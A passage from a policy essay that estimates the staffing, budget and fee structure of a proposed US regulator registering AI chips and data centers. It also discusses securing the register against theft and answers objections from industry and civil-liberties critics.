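Nuclear plants provide a rough check on these numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to collect $158.6 million in hourly charges related to power reactors in 2026. At its current hourly rate, that is roughly 5,000 staff-hours for each of 95 reactors, although the charges also cover licensing and reviews of new designs. Twelve data center visits of 20 inspector-days each would take 1,920 hours. A lower figure for a data center seems reasonable, since its inspectors would not have to judge whether the equipment could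 cause a radioactive release.

The DEA's staffing is a poor guide to how many inspectors AI chips and data centers would require. The agency has several hundred diversion investigators for about 1.7 million registrants, but most of those registrants are doctors and other practitioners whom it rarely visits.

### Budget and fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges $337 per hour of staff time. That rate covers managers, offices and support staff as well as salaries, so it is a fair basis for a budget. At that rate, an inspector would cost about $500,000 a year, and 320 inspectors would cost $160 million. Adding 170 analysts, programmers and lawyers to study usage reports and look for undeclared chips would bring the total to about $245 million a year, a quarter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $971.5 million budget.

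That estimate leaves out outside contractors and the cost of building the database, which could easily exceed its budget, as Canada's gun registry did. Recruitment could be difficult because AI companies compete for the same engineers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff in 2026 than the year before, mainly because of resignations. The hourly rate it charges rose from $318 to $337, largely because the same overhead was spread over fewer employees.

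Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from some excluded activities. The agency bills companies by the hour for inspections and also charges annual fees. In 2026 these are $5,554,000 for a power reactor, $1,975,000 for a plant that makes low-enriched fuel and $34,300 for a typical company that X-rays industrial parts. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt and small companies get a discount, which together cost the agency about $24 million in 2026.

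The DEA must also fund its drug diversion program through fees, but it charges much less. Under the fees it set in 2020, a manufacturer pays $3,699 a year, a distributor $1,850, and a pharmacy, hospital or doctor $888 for three years. These fees raise enough only because there are so many registrants. If 8,000 chip sites each paid the distributor's fee, they would raise $15 million, about 6% of the chip regulator's budget.

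A fee based on computing capacity would work better. Spreading $245 million over 15 million H100-equivalents comes to about $16 a year for each, compared with a purchase price of $30,000. A university with 140 would pay about $2,300, and Congress could exempt it at little cost. Congress should set the formula by law, so that the largest payers can't bargain over the budget of the agency that inspects them.

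### A list that spies and saboteurs would want

A foreign intelligence service that obtained a complete register would know which buildings to watch, which companies to infiltrate and which sites to attack in a war. The Commerce Department called the information it planned to collect in 2024 "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The Defense Production Act would have kept the reports confidential unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defense, but legal confidentiality doesn't prevent hackers from stealing records. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

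The addresses of the largest sites are hardly secret, since Epoch AI already finds them from public information. Once it knew that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it found the site by looking there for buildings that resembled Amazon's data centers in Indiana. But Epoch AI misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, and it often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. A stolen register would fill these gaps and also reveal exact chip counts and network links.

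Splitting the database would limit what one theft could reveal. One office could hold serial numbers and owners under code numbers, a second could hold the addresses behind the codes, and a third could hold the usage reports. Operators could keep detailed network diagrams on site and file only a hash of them. But the split could slow inspectors down. If they found 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse, they would need answers from all three offices within hours, so the law should provide an emergency procedure that requires approval from two officials and leaves a permanent record.

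Restricted access would help against dishonest employees as well as hackers. An analyst who needs one company's file should not be able to download everyone's, and the system should alert a supervisor to unusual searches. The public could still see totals. In its older list of computing clusters, Epoch AI left out the names of Chinese entries and rounded their figures to one significant digit, keeping the full data private. Pilz and colleagues explain that it did this to protect its sources, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had sometimes disappeared or been replaced with malware. Rounding would hide less in a region with only one large site.

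Delays are useful only in reporting to the public. If companies told the regulator about new clusters three months late, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before the regulator knew it existed. The regulator could instead receive reports immediately and publish regional totals a year later. Military and intelligence clusters would need separate records and inspectors with security clearances.

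None of these measures makes a leak impossible, and the damage from one is too uncertain to add to the other costs. A lower threshold puts more small, poorly guarded sites on the list, but it also makes a typical entry less valuable to an attacker.

### Objections and replies

Industry critics object to who would bear the burden as well as to its size. Omaar (2024) wrote in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, for the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects, which would hinder innovation. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP supports the concern about missed models. A lower threshold would catch more of them but increase the burden on open-source projects. Supporters can reply that an open-source project renting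 chips would not have to register them, though the operator would still name the project in a report if the rental were large.

Export rules have drawn similar complaints. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* found that the Biden administration's 2025 limits on chip exports placed "significant compliance burdens" on exporters and data centers. Some foreign data centers would have had to decide whether to disclose trade secrets to the US government. CSIS also doubted that the Commerce Department could accurately track how many more chips each country could buy. It expected companies to apply before their deals were final to secure a place in the quota, which would make the count less accurate. A domestic register without quotas would not create that incentive, but it would need equally current data.

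The Trump administration discarded those export rules, which the Commerce Department called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." But in 2026 the administration was considering new ones, according to *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* in Tom's Hardware. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would get a simplified process, larger orders would need approval, and buyers of 200,000 or more might have to accept on-site inspections. Supporters of a chip register can fairly argue that a government willing to demand inspections of foreign buyers does not consider inspections unworkable.

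Lowering the cost would not resolve Barkley and Chinault's civil-liberties objection that a family should not need special approval for its home server. Supporters can reply that even a 16-chip threshold exempts nearly every household today, but that reply will weaken if the threshold falls.

Supporters have a stronger reply on money. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips and the building. The 99 sites it tracks have 15.7 gigawatts, so they cost about $600 billion. A regulator's annual budget of $245 million would be about 0.04% of that. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost an estimated $39.3 billion, which would fund the regulator for 160 years.

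That comparison understates the burden on small owners. For someone with 16 H100s worth $500,000, the $1,600 in yearly paperwork and about $260 in fees would come to almost 0.4% of the chips' price, roughly ten times the proportion for the industry as a whole. The comparison also leaves out losses from the training ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Most of those losses would come from stopping the training, even if registration cost little.
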